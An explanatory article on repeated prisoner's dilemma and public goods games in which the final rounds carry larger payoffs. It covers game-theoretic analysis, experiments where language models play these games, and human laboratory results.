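# Cooperation and betrayal by language models in repeated games whose last rounds pay more

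## What is a repeated social dilemma, and how does a language model play one?

A social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. In a repeated social dilemma, the same players play more than one round and can see what everyone did in earlier rounds. Economists and psychologists have long used such games to study when people cooperate. Since about 2023, researchers have also had language models play them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text in reply.

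Most of these games award the same points in every round. Suppose instead that two players play ten rounds and the last is worth five times as much as any other. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In rounds 1 to 9, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect; if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. In round 10, these payoffs become 15, 5, 25 and 0. Two players who cooperate throughout finish with 42 points each. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects against a partner who is still cooperating finishes with 52, and the partner with 27. If both defect from the start, each finishes with 14. Each player has to decide what to do in round 10 and, given that, what to do in round 1.

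Defecting against a partner who has been cooperating is a betrayal. The factor of five is an end-game multiplier, and it raises the gain from a last-round betrayal from 2 points (32 instead of 30) to 10. No published experiment appears to have given language models a game in which only the late rounds are worth more points, so what researchers know about how models would play one comes mostly from games with the same payoffs in every round.

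### The prisoner's dilemma

Each round of the example is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. A player receives the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating against a defector.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
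| **You defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defection then earns more points against both a cooperator (5 rather than 3) and a defector (1 rather than 0), but two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would get 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains that theorists usually add a second condition for repeated play, 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With these payoffs, a turn-taking pair would share 5 points a round, while a cooperating pair shares 6. Multiplying all four payoffs by five preserves both conditions, so the last round of the example is still a prisoner's dilemma.

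Not all experiments meet the second condition. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models a game with the payoffs above and a "harsh" variant in which T is 7. In that variant T + S exceeds 2R, so two players who took turns defecting while the other cooperated would average 3.5 points a round each, instead of 3 from constant cooperation. Their cooperation rate, the share of decisions that are cooperative, would be only 50 per cent even though they score more than a pair that always cooperates.

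### The public goods game

For larger groups the usual social dilemma is the public goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment of e tokens and puts some number c of them into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor m and divides the result equally among all n players, whoever contributed. If C is the total that the group put in, a player's payoff for the round is:

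payoff = e − c + (m × C) / n

*Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments* has this formula for groups of four people with 20 tokens each. Take four players with 10 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6, and let each contribute everything or nothing:

| Number who contribute | Payoff of a contributor | Payoff of a free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
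| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

A free-rider, who takes a share of the pool without paying in, always ends 10 tokens ahead of a contributor in the same group. Whatever the others do, a player who switches from contributing to free-riding gains 6 tokens: if the other three all contribute, for example, the payoff rises from 16 to 22. The reason lies in the marginal return, m/n, which is what a contributor gets back from one token put into the pool. Here it is 1.6/4 = 0.4. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6, while the group as a whole turns one token into 1.6. As *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* sets out, contributing nothing is the best choice for the individual whenever the marginal return is below 1, and contributing everything is best for the group whenever n times the marginal return is above 1. Together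 these conditions require m to lie between 1 and n. (An end-game multiplier that raised m alone could push it past n and abolish the dilemma.)

The prisoner's dilemma is closely related to this game. If two players each have 10 tokens, the multiplier is still 1.6, and each player contributes either everything or nothing, the payoffs are T = 18, R = 16, P = 10 and S = 8, which satisfy both conditions.

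Free-riding is more profitable when the multiplier m is lower. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran a three-player version in which each model either contributed 10 tokens or kept them, with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. A contributor gets back about 3.7 of the 10 tokens at a multiplier of 1.1 and about 9.7 at 2.9. Free-riding is still the selfish choice at 2.9, but it gains a player only a third of a token. When players can split their endowment, researchers measure the cooperation rate as the share of the endowment that goes into the pool.

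### Known and unknown endings

When players know in advance how many rounds there will be, the game has a known horizon, and the standard way to solve it is backward induction, which starts at the last round and works towards the first. In a ten-round game, nothing follows round 10, so no one can reward cooperation or punish defection there. Round 10 is therefore a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and both players defect. Both can foresee this in round 9, and since cooperating then would not change what happens in round 10, they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. If all ten rounds have the same payoffs, two players who follow this reasoning earn 10 points each, whereas they would earn 30 each by cooperating throughout. Making the last round worth five times as much doesn't change the reasoning. Defecting in that round earns 25 points instead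 of 15 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so it is still the better choice, as it is in a normal round, where the payoffs are 5 instead of 3 and 1 instead of 0.

The conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises are demanding. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also stay certain even after, say, eight rounds in which the partner has always cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of indeterminate length, except in the final few rounds. It also surveys several ways to weaken the assumptions, one of which is to suppose that players treat nearly equal totals as equally good. A player who sees little difference between 30 and 32 points has little reason to betray in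 round 10 of the level game. This defence of cooperation looks weaker when the last round pays more and the totals are 42 and 52.

Players can't reason backward from the last round if they don't know which round that will be. In the usual model, the game continues after each round with probability p, so it lasts 1/(1 − p) rounds on average. Whether cooperation can hold then depends on how players respond to each other, and theorists often use two simple strategies to study this. A player using **tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A player using **grim trigger** cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for the rest of the game.

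Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating for as long as the game lasts is worth 3/(1 − p) points in expectation. Defecting now brings 5 points, followed by 1 point in each later round, which comes to 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. In terms of the four payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). So with these numbers, an even chance of another round is already enough to make cooperation a rational reply to grim trigger. It does not make cooperation the only rational outcome: two players who always defect are also giving best replies to each other, at any value of p. And the end has to be truly open. If both players know an upper limit to the number of rounds, even one far larger than the likely length, backward induction can start from that limit.

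Experiments differ in what they tell language models about when the game will end. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the continuation probability in a repeated trust game from 0.70 to 0.95, giving expected lengths of 3.3 to 20 rounds. Most models earned the most per round when the expected length was about 13. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) ran games of 30 rounds without telling the models how many there would be. The wording can affect the result. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more under a stated continuation probability than under a fixed end, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens depending on the sampling temperature (a setting for how random the replies are). Smaller models gave the same response either way.

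A model's cooperation can be misinterpreted if the model wasn't told when the game would end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) judged models' cooperation against the backward-induction benchmark. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt contained only the current round number and nothing about when play would stop. A corrected version withdrew the comparison. The models had cooperated in roughly 89 to 95 per cent of valid responses, through to round 15. Since they had no known final round to reason backwards from, this cooperation is compatible with sound strategy and isn't evidence that they failed to reason backwards.

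### How a language model plays

A language model called in this way has no memory of earlier rounds, so the experimenter's program has to put everything the model can use about the game into a new prompt for every move. Several later studies follow the prompt design that Akata, Schulz and colleagues developed in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. The prompt first states the rules in plain sentences: the two options, what each combination pays, and how many rounds there will be. It then lists what both players chose and won in each finished round, one line per round, and ends by asking which option the model chooses.

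The program sends one such prompt to each player, written from that player's side. It reads the action from each reply, looks up the payoffs, adds the result to both histories and starts the next round. Neither prompt includes the other player's choice for the current round, so the moves count as simultaneous even if the replies arrive seconds apart. A public goods game uses the same loop, but the history lists the contributions and payoffs of the whole group. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had the models exchange messages after each decision, and their program reversed one intended action in ten at random, so a defection was not reliable evidence of a partner's intention.

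Most of these prompts give the options neutral labels instead of "cooperate" and "defect". Akata and colleagues called them J and F, because the usual names suggest what a decent player would do and may also trigger associations with the many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma in a model's training data. Affonso drew one of six letter pairs at random for each game and shuffled the order of the two options in every round. Shuffling helps separate a model's choice of move from a tendency to pick the option in a particular position. Akata and colleagues found that several smaller open models picked whichever option came first more than 95 per cent of the time, and left them out of the main experiments. Huynh and colleagues also used neutral labels in their two-player games, but "Option A" always meant defection, so a model that merely favoured A would look selfish. Even with neutral labels,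 a model trained on enough game theory could probably recognise a prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 alone.

The part of the design that has changed most is how much a model may write before choosing a move. Akata and colleagues asked for a single token, in effect one letter, and set the temperature to 0 so that the model always gave its most probable answer. They tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all long since superseded. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 did resume cooperating when told that the other player might make mistakes. Akata and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might lack a mechanism for backward induction, but a one-letter answer is a poor test of that because it leaves no room to work through ten rounds in writing. Affonso's models could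 write up to 4,096 tokens before settling on a move, and those with a separate thinking mode could write up to 16,384.

The other seat at the table can hold a copy of the same model, a different model, or a short program that follows a fixed strategy. In a game between copies, each copy has its own prompt and usually no information that its partner is a twin. Games between different models come closer to a market in which firms' agents deal with one another, but a low cooperation rate may then be the partner's doing. A fixed strategy removes that doubt, since every model faces the same behaviour. It also gives the experimenter an exact best reply to compare with the model's play. For ten rounds with a known end and the payoffs above, the best replies are as follows:

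| Fixed strategy of the partner | Best reply | Points, level rounds | Points, last round × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect throughout | 50 | 70 |
| Always defect | Defect throughout | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 52 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 52 |

A purely selfish player who knew its partner's strategy would thus cooperate 90 per cent of the time against tit-for-tat and never against an unconditional cooperator. A player's average cooperation rate therefore depends on its mix of partners. Affonso's sixteen mostly smaller models played both one another and fixed strategies, with five games for each pairing. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only fixed strategies, once each per game. Differences in partners may explain part of any gap in cooperation rates between frontier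 and small models in that dataset.

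## What does a larger payoff in the last rounds change in theory?

In the ten-round example, the end-game multiplier increased all four payoffs of the last round. An experimenter could instead multiply only what a defector earns or, in a public goods game, only what the pool pays out. All three methods make the last round worth more, but only multiplying every payoff is sure to preserve the dilemma.

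### Three kinds of end-game multiplier

Multiplying all of a round's payoffs by a positive weight w gives 5w, 3w, w and 0, which keeps their ranking the same. If the players know how many rounds there are, backward induction therefore still leads selfish players to defect in every round. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, shows that constant defection is also the only outcome of any Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither player could do better by changing only their own plan. That proof, too, uses only the ranking of the payoffs. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove a similar result for the games they give to language-model agents, in which one agent at a time can accept a loss to give another a larger benefit.

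In a public goods game, the equivalent is to multiply everyone's earnings for the round. In the earlier four-player example, a weight of 5 raises the gain from free-riding from 6 tokens to 30.

Multiplying only the temptation payoff T can make the combined payoff higher when one player defects than when both cooperate. In an ordinary round, two cooperators earn 6 points between them, while a defector and a cooperator earn 5. The defector and cooperator earn more in total once the multiplier on T exceeds 1.2, and they earn 25 points at a multiplier of 5. Both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but over two rounds at that multiplier, they would get 25 points each by taking turns defecting, against 6 each by cooperating in both. A player who defects may therefore be taking points from a partner or trying to maximise the joint total, and the choice alone doesn't show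 which. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, exclude such games from their main analysis.

The game changes more if the experimenter multiplies everything a defector earns, including the 1 point for mutual defection. Above a multiplier of 3, two defectors earn more than two cooperators, so the players have no reason to cooperate. A prompt with the wording "betrayal pays five times as much in the final round" could describe either version.

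Raising the pool multiplier in a public goods game has the opposite effect, because players lose less by contributing. In the same four-player game, doubling the multiplier from 1.6 to 3.2 cuts the gain from withholding all 10 tokens from 6 to 2. Above a multiplier of 4, the marginal return exceeds 1, so contributing maximizes a player's own payoff.

According to EvoLudo's *Public goods games*, an online tutorial, free-riders still earn more than contributors in a mixed group even when the multiplier is larger than the number of players, so comparing players' scores can mislead. Suppose the last round multiplies the pool by 8, five times the usual 1.6, and three of the four players contribute all 10 of their tokens. Each player receives 60 from the pool, and the free-rider, who also kept 10, finishes with 70. Had the free-rider contributed as well, everyone would have received 80. The free-rider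 finished ahead of the others but with 10 fewer tokens than contributing would have earned. A rise in contributions in such a round is therefore not evidence that high stakes encourage cooperation against self-interest, because contributing is in each player's own interest.

From here on, the multiplier is a round weight, applied to all the payoffs of a round.

### Ten rounds against a grim-trigger partner

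Backward induction assumes that both players are selfish and that each is certain the other is too. Larger payoffs in the last rounds matter much more to a player whose partner will cooperate until provoked. An example is a ten-round game against a partner who plays grim trigger, with payoffs multiplied by 1 in rounds 1 to 8, by 2 in round 9 and by 5 in round 10.

The weights add up to 15, so constant cooperation earns 3 × 15 = 45 points. A player who defects only in round 10 earns 55 points: 3 × 10 = 30 in the first nine rounds and 5 × 5 = 25 in the last. A player who defects from round 9 onwards earns 39 points: 24 in the first eight rounds, 5 × 2 = 10 in round 9, and only 1 × 5 = 5 in round 10 because the partner also defects by then.

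| Plan against grim trigger | Equal weights | Weights 1 (eight times), 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 | 45 |
| Defect only in round 10 | 32 | 55 |
| Defect from round 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Defect from round 8 | 28 | 33 |
| Defect from round 1 | 14 | 19 |

The heavier ending makes betrayal in the last round more rewarding, but it also increases the loss from betraying one round too soon, from 2 points to 16, compared with waiting until the last round. A player who starts defecting in round 9 scores the same as one who never defects when the rounds have equal weights, but 6 points less with the heavier ending.

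A player who betrays in round t instead of round t + 1 gains T − R in round t, because the partner is still cooperating. The player loses T − P in round t + 1, when they could otherwise have exploited the partner. With weights, the gain is 2 × wₜ and the loss is 4 × wₜ₊₁, so betraying earlier is better only if the next round has less than half the weight of the current one. This never happens when weights rise, but it can when a heavy round is followed by a light one. If round 9 has weight 5 and all other rounds have weight 1, betraying in round 9 earns 50 points and waiting until round 10 earns 44.

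An average cooperation rate can be misleading when rounds have different weights. A player who makes the best reply in the table's weighted game cooperates in nine rounds of ten, a rate of 90 per cent, but those nine rounds carry only two-thirds of the total weight. Betraying in the remaining round gains the player 10 points and lowers the partner's total by 15, from 45 to 30.

A partner who expects a defection in the last round can gain by defecting earlier. Suppose the partner is sure that the other player will cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10. The partner gets 35 points by waiting until round 10 to defect and 39 by defecting first, in round 9. The first player could anticipate that too and defect in round 8, and cooperation unravels from there. Defecting first in round 9 gains the partner 2 × w₉, whatever round 10 is worth, provided that the partner is certain the other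 player will defect in round 10. If the partner thinks the other player might cooperate to the end, a heavily weighted round 10 is a reason to wait.

Rasmusen describes a variation in which the players commit to complete plans, one after the other. Depending on the payoffs, the player who commits first may choose grim trigger and accept a betrayal in the last round, because a plan to defect would lead the second player to defect even earlier. When all rounds have equal weight, the first player gets 27 points by accepting the betrayal and 25 by planning to defect in round 10, since the second player then defects from round 9. When round 9 has a weight of 2 and round 10 a weight of 5, accepting the betrayal is still better, by 30 points to 29. When only round 10 has extra weight, planning to defect in that round is better, by 29 points to 27.

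### When the end is unknown

Without a known last round, the question is whether the value of future cooperation outweighs the gain from defecting now. Let p again be the probability that the game continues after each round. In round t, a player facing grim trigger gains wₜ(T − R) by defecting. In every later round that takes place, the player earns P instead of R. Cooperation is a best reply if

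wₜ(T − R) ≤ (R − P)(p·wₜ₊₁ + p²·wₜ₊₂ + p³·wₜ₊₃ + …).

With equal weights, the bracket on the right equals p/(1 − p), and the condition reduces to the familiar threshold p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Multiplying every round's payoffs by the same factor does not change the condition, because the factor cancels. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, T − R and R − P both equal 2, so the condition is that the present round must be worth no more than all the later rounds together, with each later round's value multiplied by its chance of being reached.

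With a continuation probability of 0.8, the players can expect four more rounds on average after any round, so cooperation can survive a single round worth up to four times as much as the others. Sustaining cooperation in a round worth five times as much would require a continuation probability of at least 5/6.

A steady rise in the weights makes cooperation easier. If each round is worth g times the one before and p is the continuation probability, p × g must be at least 1/2. When stakes grow by half each round, a continuation probability of 1/3 is enough. When each round is worth only 0.6 of the one before, the probability must be at least 5/6. The prediction therefore depends on how the current round's weight compares with the weights of later rounds, not on high stakes alone.

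Economists reached the same conclusion by studying cartels. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, consider N firms that keep prices high by threatening to compete hard forever if any of them cheats. A firm that slightly undercuts the others can take the whole market and earn about N times its usual share of the profit. That gain grows with current demand, but the punishment doesn't. Demand in this model varies independently from one period to the next, so a boom doesn't change the future profits a cheater expects to lose. Cheating therefore pays when demand is high enough. If firms can adjust their prices finely, they lower them in booms until the temptation is gone. If they can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price, which is closer to a choice between cooperating and defecting, they compete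 in booms and collude the rest of the time.

This second case complicates the grim-trigger calculation because two players who both see that cooperation can't hold in a round with fivefold payoffs may expect defection there, leave it unpunished and go back to cooperating afterwards. An observer would be wrong to count that defection as a betrayal.

Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, drop the assumption that expected future demand is the same whatever demand is today. Demand in their model follows a cycle, so firms can expect it to keep rising or falling for a while. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but collusion is hardest in a recession, when a price war would cost firms little in lost profits. Similarly, in a game with weighted rounds, a run of low-weight rounds ahead can undo cooperation even if the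 current round has ordinary stakes.

This assumes that play may continue after the heavy round. If players know that the heavy round is the last, the right-hand side of the condition is zero and no purely selfish player cooperates in it. So if an experimenter hides the length of a game but tells the players that its final round will count fivefold, they can tell that a round is the last as soon as they see that it counts fivefold. To keep the ending uncertain, the experimenter would have to assign the heavy weights to certain round numbers, or at random, and leave a real chance of further play after each heavy round.

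The backward-induction result can fail even when players are only slightly uncertain about when the game ends. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium. The number is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without limit.

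### How doubt about the partner supports cooperation

Kreps and colleagues kept the number of rounds known but relaxed the assumption that each player is certain the other is selfish. In their model, one player, Column, thinks the other, Row, is almost certainly selfish, but allows a small probability q that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Row knows which type of player it is.

Suppose Row is selfish. As long as Row behaves exactly as a tit-for-tat player would, Column can't tell. The first time Row defects against a Column who has just cooperated, it becomes common knowledge that Row is selfish. Backward induction then applies to the remaining rounds, and both players defect to the end. A selfish Row who defects early therefore gets a higher payoff in one round but loses all future cooperation.

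Column can test Row at little risk, for example by playing grim trigger. Against a real tit-for-tat player, this plan earns the full reward of cooperation in every remaining round. Against anyone else, Column is exploited for at most one round. The possible gain grows with the number of rounds left while the possible loss stays fixed, so with enough rounds left the test is worthwhile even if q is small. Because Column has a reason to keep cooperating, Row has a reason to keep imitating a tit-for-tat player. Both may be entirely selfish. A player who cooperates for these reasons is called a reputation builder.

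Kreps and colleagues turned this reasoning into a bound. They rescaled the payoffs so that mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation 1, and wrote a for the temptation and b for the sucker's payoff. A selfish Row is certain to play tit-for-tat as long as the number of rounds remaining is greater than

(2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become a = 2 and b = −0.5 on this scale, and the expression becomes 6/q + 2. If Column thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, Row imitates one whenever more than 62 rounds remain. Row therefore does so for the first 38 rounds of a 100-round game and the first 938 rounds of a 1,000-round game. The total number of rounds in which either player defects also has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

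The formula guarantees nothing for a game of ten rounds. Even if q were 1, its guarantee would cover only the first two. But the bounds are loose, as Kreps and colleagues point out with an example. For one set of payoffs and a partner certain to play tit-for-tat, their limit allows defection in the last ten rounds, although Column should defect only in the last. Cooperation in short games can therefore fit the theory, even though the theorem doesn't require it.

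### Why a heavier ending strengthens the motive

A two-round game with weights w₁ and w₂ can be solved exactly and shows the effect of the weights. Both selfish players defect in round 2. A selfish Row also defects in round 1, because Column will defect in round 2 whatever Row does. The only remaining question is whether Column should cooperate in round 1.

Cooperating has a price. If Row is a tit-for-tat player, Column earns 3 instead of 5 in round 1; if Row is selfish, 0 instead of 1. In return, a tit-for-tat Row will cooperate in round 2, where Column can defect and earn 5 instead of 1. Column should cooperate in round 1 if

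4q × w₂ ≥ w₁ × (2q + (1 − q)),

which rearranges to q ≥ w₁/(4w₂ − w₁).

Larger payoffs at the end make cooperation rational even when Column is much less confident of facing a tit-for-tat player. With equal weights, Column needs to believe the chance is at least 1 in 3. With weights of 2 and 5, 1 in 9 is enough. If the last round is worth five times as much as the first, 1 in 19 is enough.

Row's motive changes in the same way once there are more than two rounds. If Column is cooperating, a selfish Row gives up 2 × wₜ by cooperating in round t. If this keeps Column cooperating for one more round, Row can earn an extra 4 × wₜ₊₁ by defecting then. Both players' calculations depend on the ratio of the next round's weight to the current round's. If the last two rounds both count fivefold, Column's threshold in the second-to-last round is 1 in 3, the same as if neither were multiplied.

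Column cooperates in round 1 so that it can defect profitably in round 2, so the heavier last round supports the early cooperation and raises the payoff from the betrayal that ends it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses a related pattern in which a person builds trust through reliable behaviour and may later profit by exploiting it. *Starting Small and Commitment* shows a more benign use of small initial stakes. Its partners don't know each other's intentions and choose the stakes of their relationship together. In the best equilibria, they generally start with low stakes and let them grow, and partners with good intentions can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. Real people aren't all selfish, and *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) shows that a heavier second round should also raise first-round cooperation among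 players whose taste for cooperating varies.

Among selfish players, a larger payoff at the end should therefore lead to more cooperation in the early rounds, followed by a sharper drop. A player who still cooperates in a high-paying final round is a terminal cooperator, and reputation can't explain that choice because no punishment can follow.

The reputation argument also holds when Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then still has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, and Column does better by pretending to be fooled. Kreps and colleagues extend this to further layers of belief and find that cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as Row's selfishness isn't common knowledge.

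Cooperation is more sensitive to what kind of partner the players think they might face. In a second model, Kreps and colleagues replace the tit-for-tat player with one who enjoys cooperating when the other cooperates too. If only one player might be of this type, both defect throughout. If each suspects that the other might be, they may either cooperate until the last few rounds or defect, depending on what they expect of each other. If the only unusual partner Column can imagine is one who always cooperates, Column has no reason to cooperate in any round, because such a partner would cooperate in the fivefold last round whatever Column had done before.

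## What do people do when most of the payoff comes at the end?

Andreoni and Samuelson tested almost the situation the theory describes. They had students play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner, and varied the second round's share of the money from game to game. When most of the money was at stake in the second round, the students cooperated far more in the first round and less in the second.

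### Moving the stakes to the second round

The experiment took place at the University of Wisconsin in 2002, with 110 undergraduates in five sessions of 22. Each student played 20 two-round games, each with a different partner, for a total of 1,100 games. In each round, a student could either pull x points to themselves or push 3x points to their partner. If both pushed, each got 3x; if both pulled, each got x. If one pulled while the other pushed, the one who pulled got 4x and the other got nothing. Pulling is therefore defection, and it earns a player x points more than pushing, whatever the partner does.

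The values of x in the two rounds always added up to 10. For each pair, the computer drew the second round's share of that total at random, in steps of a tenth. A share of 0.6, for example, meant that x was 4 in the first round and 6 in the second.

| Second round's share of the stakes | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 2 | Pair's joint earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | – | 25.4 |
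| 0.1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 27% | 27.4 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 0.4 | 24% | 22% | 29.2 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 0.8 | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 1 | – | 10% | 24.2 |

The endgame effect is the cooperation rate in the last round minus the rate in the round before it. Here it falls from +21 percentage points when the second round's share of the total payoff is 0.1 to −28 at equal stakes and −70 at a share of 0.9. A second round worth five times the first has a share of 5/6, between the rows for 0.8 and 0.9. At that split, roughly three in four students would cooperate in the first round and one in ten in the second.

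Much of that drop came from betrayal. Both rounds had something at stake in 894 of the games, and both players cooperated in the first round of 232 of these. They both cooperated again in only 26 of the 232. In 79, one player betrayed the other, and in 127 both defected. Players rarely went from both cooperating to both defecting when the first round counted for more, but they often did when the second round counted for more.

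Because the total was fixed, raising the stakes in the second round lowered them in the first, so students gave up less by cooperating early and had more to gain from it later. We can separate these two effects by comparing rounds with the same stakes. With 4 of the 10 points at stake, 55 per cent of students cooperated if the round came first and 22 per cent if it came last. With 1 point at stake, the figures were 78 and 38 per cent. The prospect of another round clearly mattered, but so did the stakes, since students cooperated more when less was at stake even in the last round. An end-game multiplier that leaves the early rounds unchanged wouldn't reduce what players give up by cooperating early, so it might increase early cooperation by less than the table suggests.

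The students also cooperated less with practice. Over all 20 games, they cooperated in 44 per cent of first rounds and 20 per cent of second rounds (leaving out games with all the stakes in one round). In the last ten games, the rates were 35 and 11 per cent. Their first-round choices depended on the split at least as strongly as before.

### Conditional cooperators

Selfish players who suspect that their partner might play tit-for-tat would also cooperate more in round 1 as the stakes in round 2 rose relative to those in round 1, but not in this gradual way. With these payoffs, cooperating in round 1 is in their interest if the chance of meeting such a partner is at least x₁/(3x₂). If they all put that chance at one in three, they would all switch from defecting to cooperating when the two rounds had equal stakes. Differences in belief could make the change more gradual, but they wouldn't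 explain why anyone who isn't a tit-for-tat player cooperates in round 2.

Andreoni and Samuelson assume instead that people differ in their taste for cooperation. In a one-off game, each player prefers to cooperate if the probability that the partner will cooperate is above the player's own threshold. A player with a threshold below 0 always cooperates, one with a threshold above 1 never does, and those in between are conditional cooperators.

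In their worked example, thresholds are spread evenly from −0.5 to 1.5. In a one-off game, everyone with a threshold below 0.5 cooperates. That is half the population, so a player whose threshold is exactly 0.5 expects the partner to cooperate with probability 0.5 and is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. When a second round follows, cooperating in the first also makes the partner more optimistic and so more likely to cooperate later. As the second round's share of the payoff rises from 0 to 2/3, the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 1, and first-round cooperation rises from 50 to 75 per cent. All of these cooperators are willing to cooperate again with a partner who also cooperated, so mutual cooperation continues into the second round.

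Above a share of 2/3, players who would never cooperate in a one-off game start to cooperate in the first round to exploit their partners in the second. First-round cooperation then becomes a less reliable sign of good intentions, and some conditional cooperators defect in the second round out of caution. The example overestimates how often real students cooperate. At equal stakes, it implies cooperation in more than a third of second-round choices, but the students cooperated in 14 per cent.

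The cooperation rates explain why joint earnings peak where they do. A pair earns 20 points if both players always defect, and each push adds 2x to the pair's total. At a share of 0.6, first-round cooperation added about 9 points on average and second-round cooperation about 4. At 0.9, many more students cooperated in the first round, but that round was worth so little that their cooperation added only 3 points, and second-round cooperation added another 3. A curve fitted to all the games peaks at a share of 0.65, and one fitted to the last ten games of each session peaks at 0.68. Pairs therefore earned most when the second round was worth about one and a half to two times the first, well below five times.

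Average cooperation over the two rounds was higher at a share of 0.8 (45 per cent) than at 0.6 (about 36 per cent), but pairs earned less at 0.8.

### When players choose the split

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, let the players set the stakes. Before each game, both players proposed how to split the stakes between the two rounds, and the computer picked one proposal at random without revealing whose it was. In the first six games, 61 per cent of players proposed, on average, to put more on the first round. In the last six of the 20 games, 54 per cent put more on the second. In a separate session of 40 games, the share who put more on the second round grew from 45 to 64 per cent. The split that maximised joint earnings was almost the same as before, at about 0.66.

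Over the last ten games, pairs who proposed their own splits earned about 10 per cent more than pairs with imposed splits. Better splits explain only part of this, because at shares of 0.4 to 0.6 the pairs who proposed their own still earned about 19 per cent more than pairs who had been given similar splits by chance. Cooperative people may be more inclined to propose such splits, or players may take a moderate proposal as a sign of good faith. In theory it needn't be one, since a player who plans to betray can gain by proposing the same split as everyone else.

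Andreoni and colleagues looked for such a signal among players whose proposal had lost the draw, since these players could see what their partner had proposed. In the last ten games, they were more likely to cooperate in the first round if they had proposed a moderate split and saw that their partner had proposed a different moderate one. The effect disappears when all 20 games are included, so the evidence for signalling is suggestive at best.

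### The last round of longer games

In longer games, people usually cooperate at first and stop near the end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. In all six, players knew how many rounds there would be, and the payoffs were the same in every round. In two of the earlier ten-round experiments, experienced players cooperated in 86 and 93 per cent of first rounds but only 0 and 7 per cent of last rounds. In a third, with an unusually small gain from defecting, cooperation fell from 67 per cent in first rounds to 27 per cent in last rounds.

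The new experiment varied the number of rounds and the payoffs. Suppose each player either plays grim trigger or always defects. Embrey and colleagues predicted first-round cooperation from how likely a player must think it is that the partner plays grim trigger for grim trigger to be the player's better choice. The table gives this minimum probability and the cooperation rates for games 16 to 30.

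| Game | Minimum belief | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, large gain from defecting | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| 8 rounds, large gain from defecting | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| 4 rounds, small gain from defecting | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| 8 rounds, small gain from defecting | 19% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle games differ in length but require the same belief, and their first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly. A longer game thus seems to encourage cooperation mainly because players can gain more by cooperating, not because people find it harder to reason backward through eight rounds than through four.

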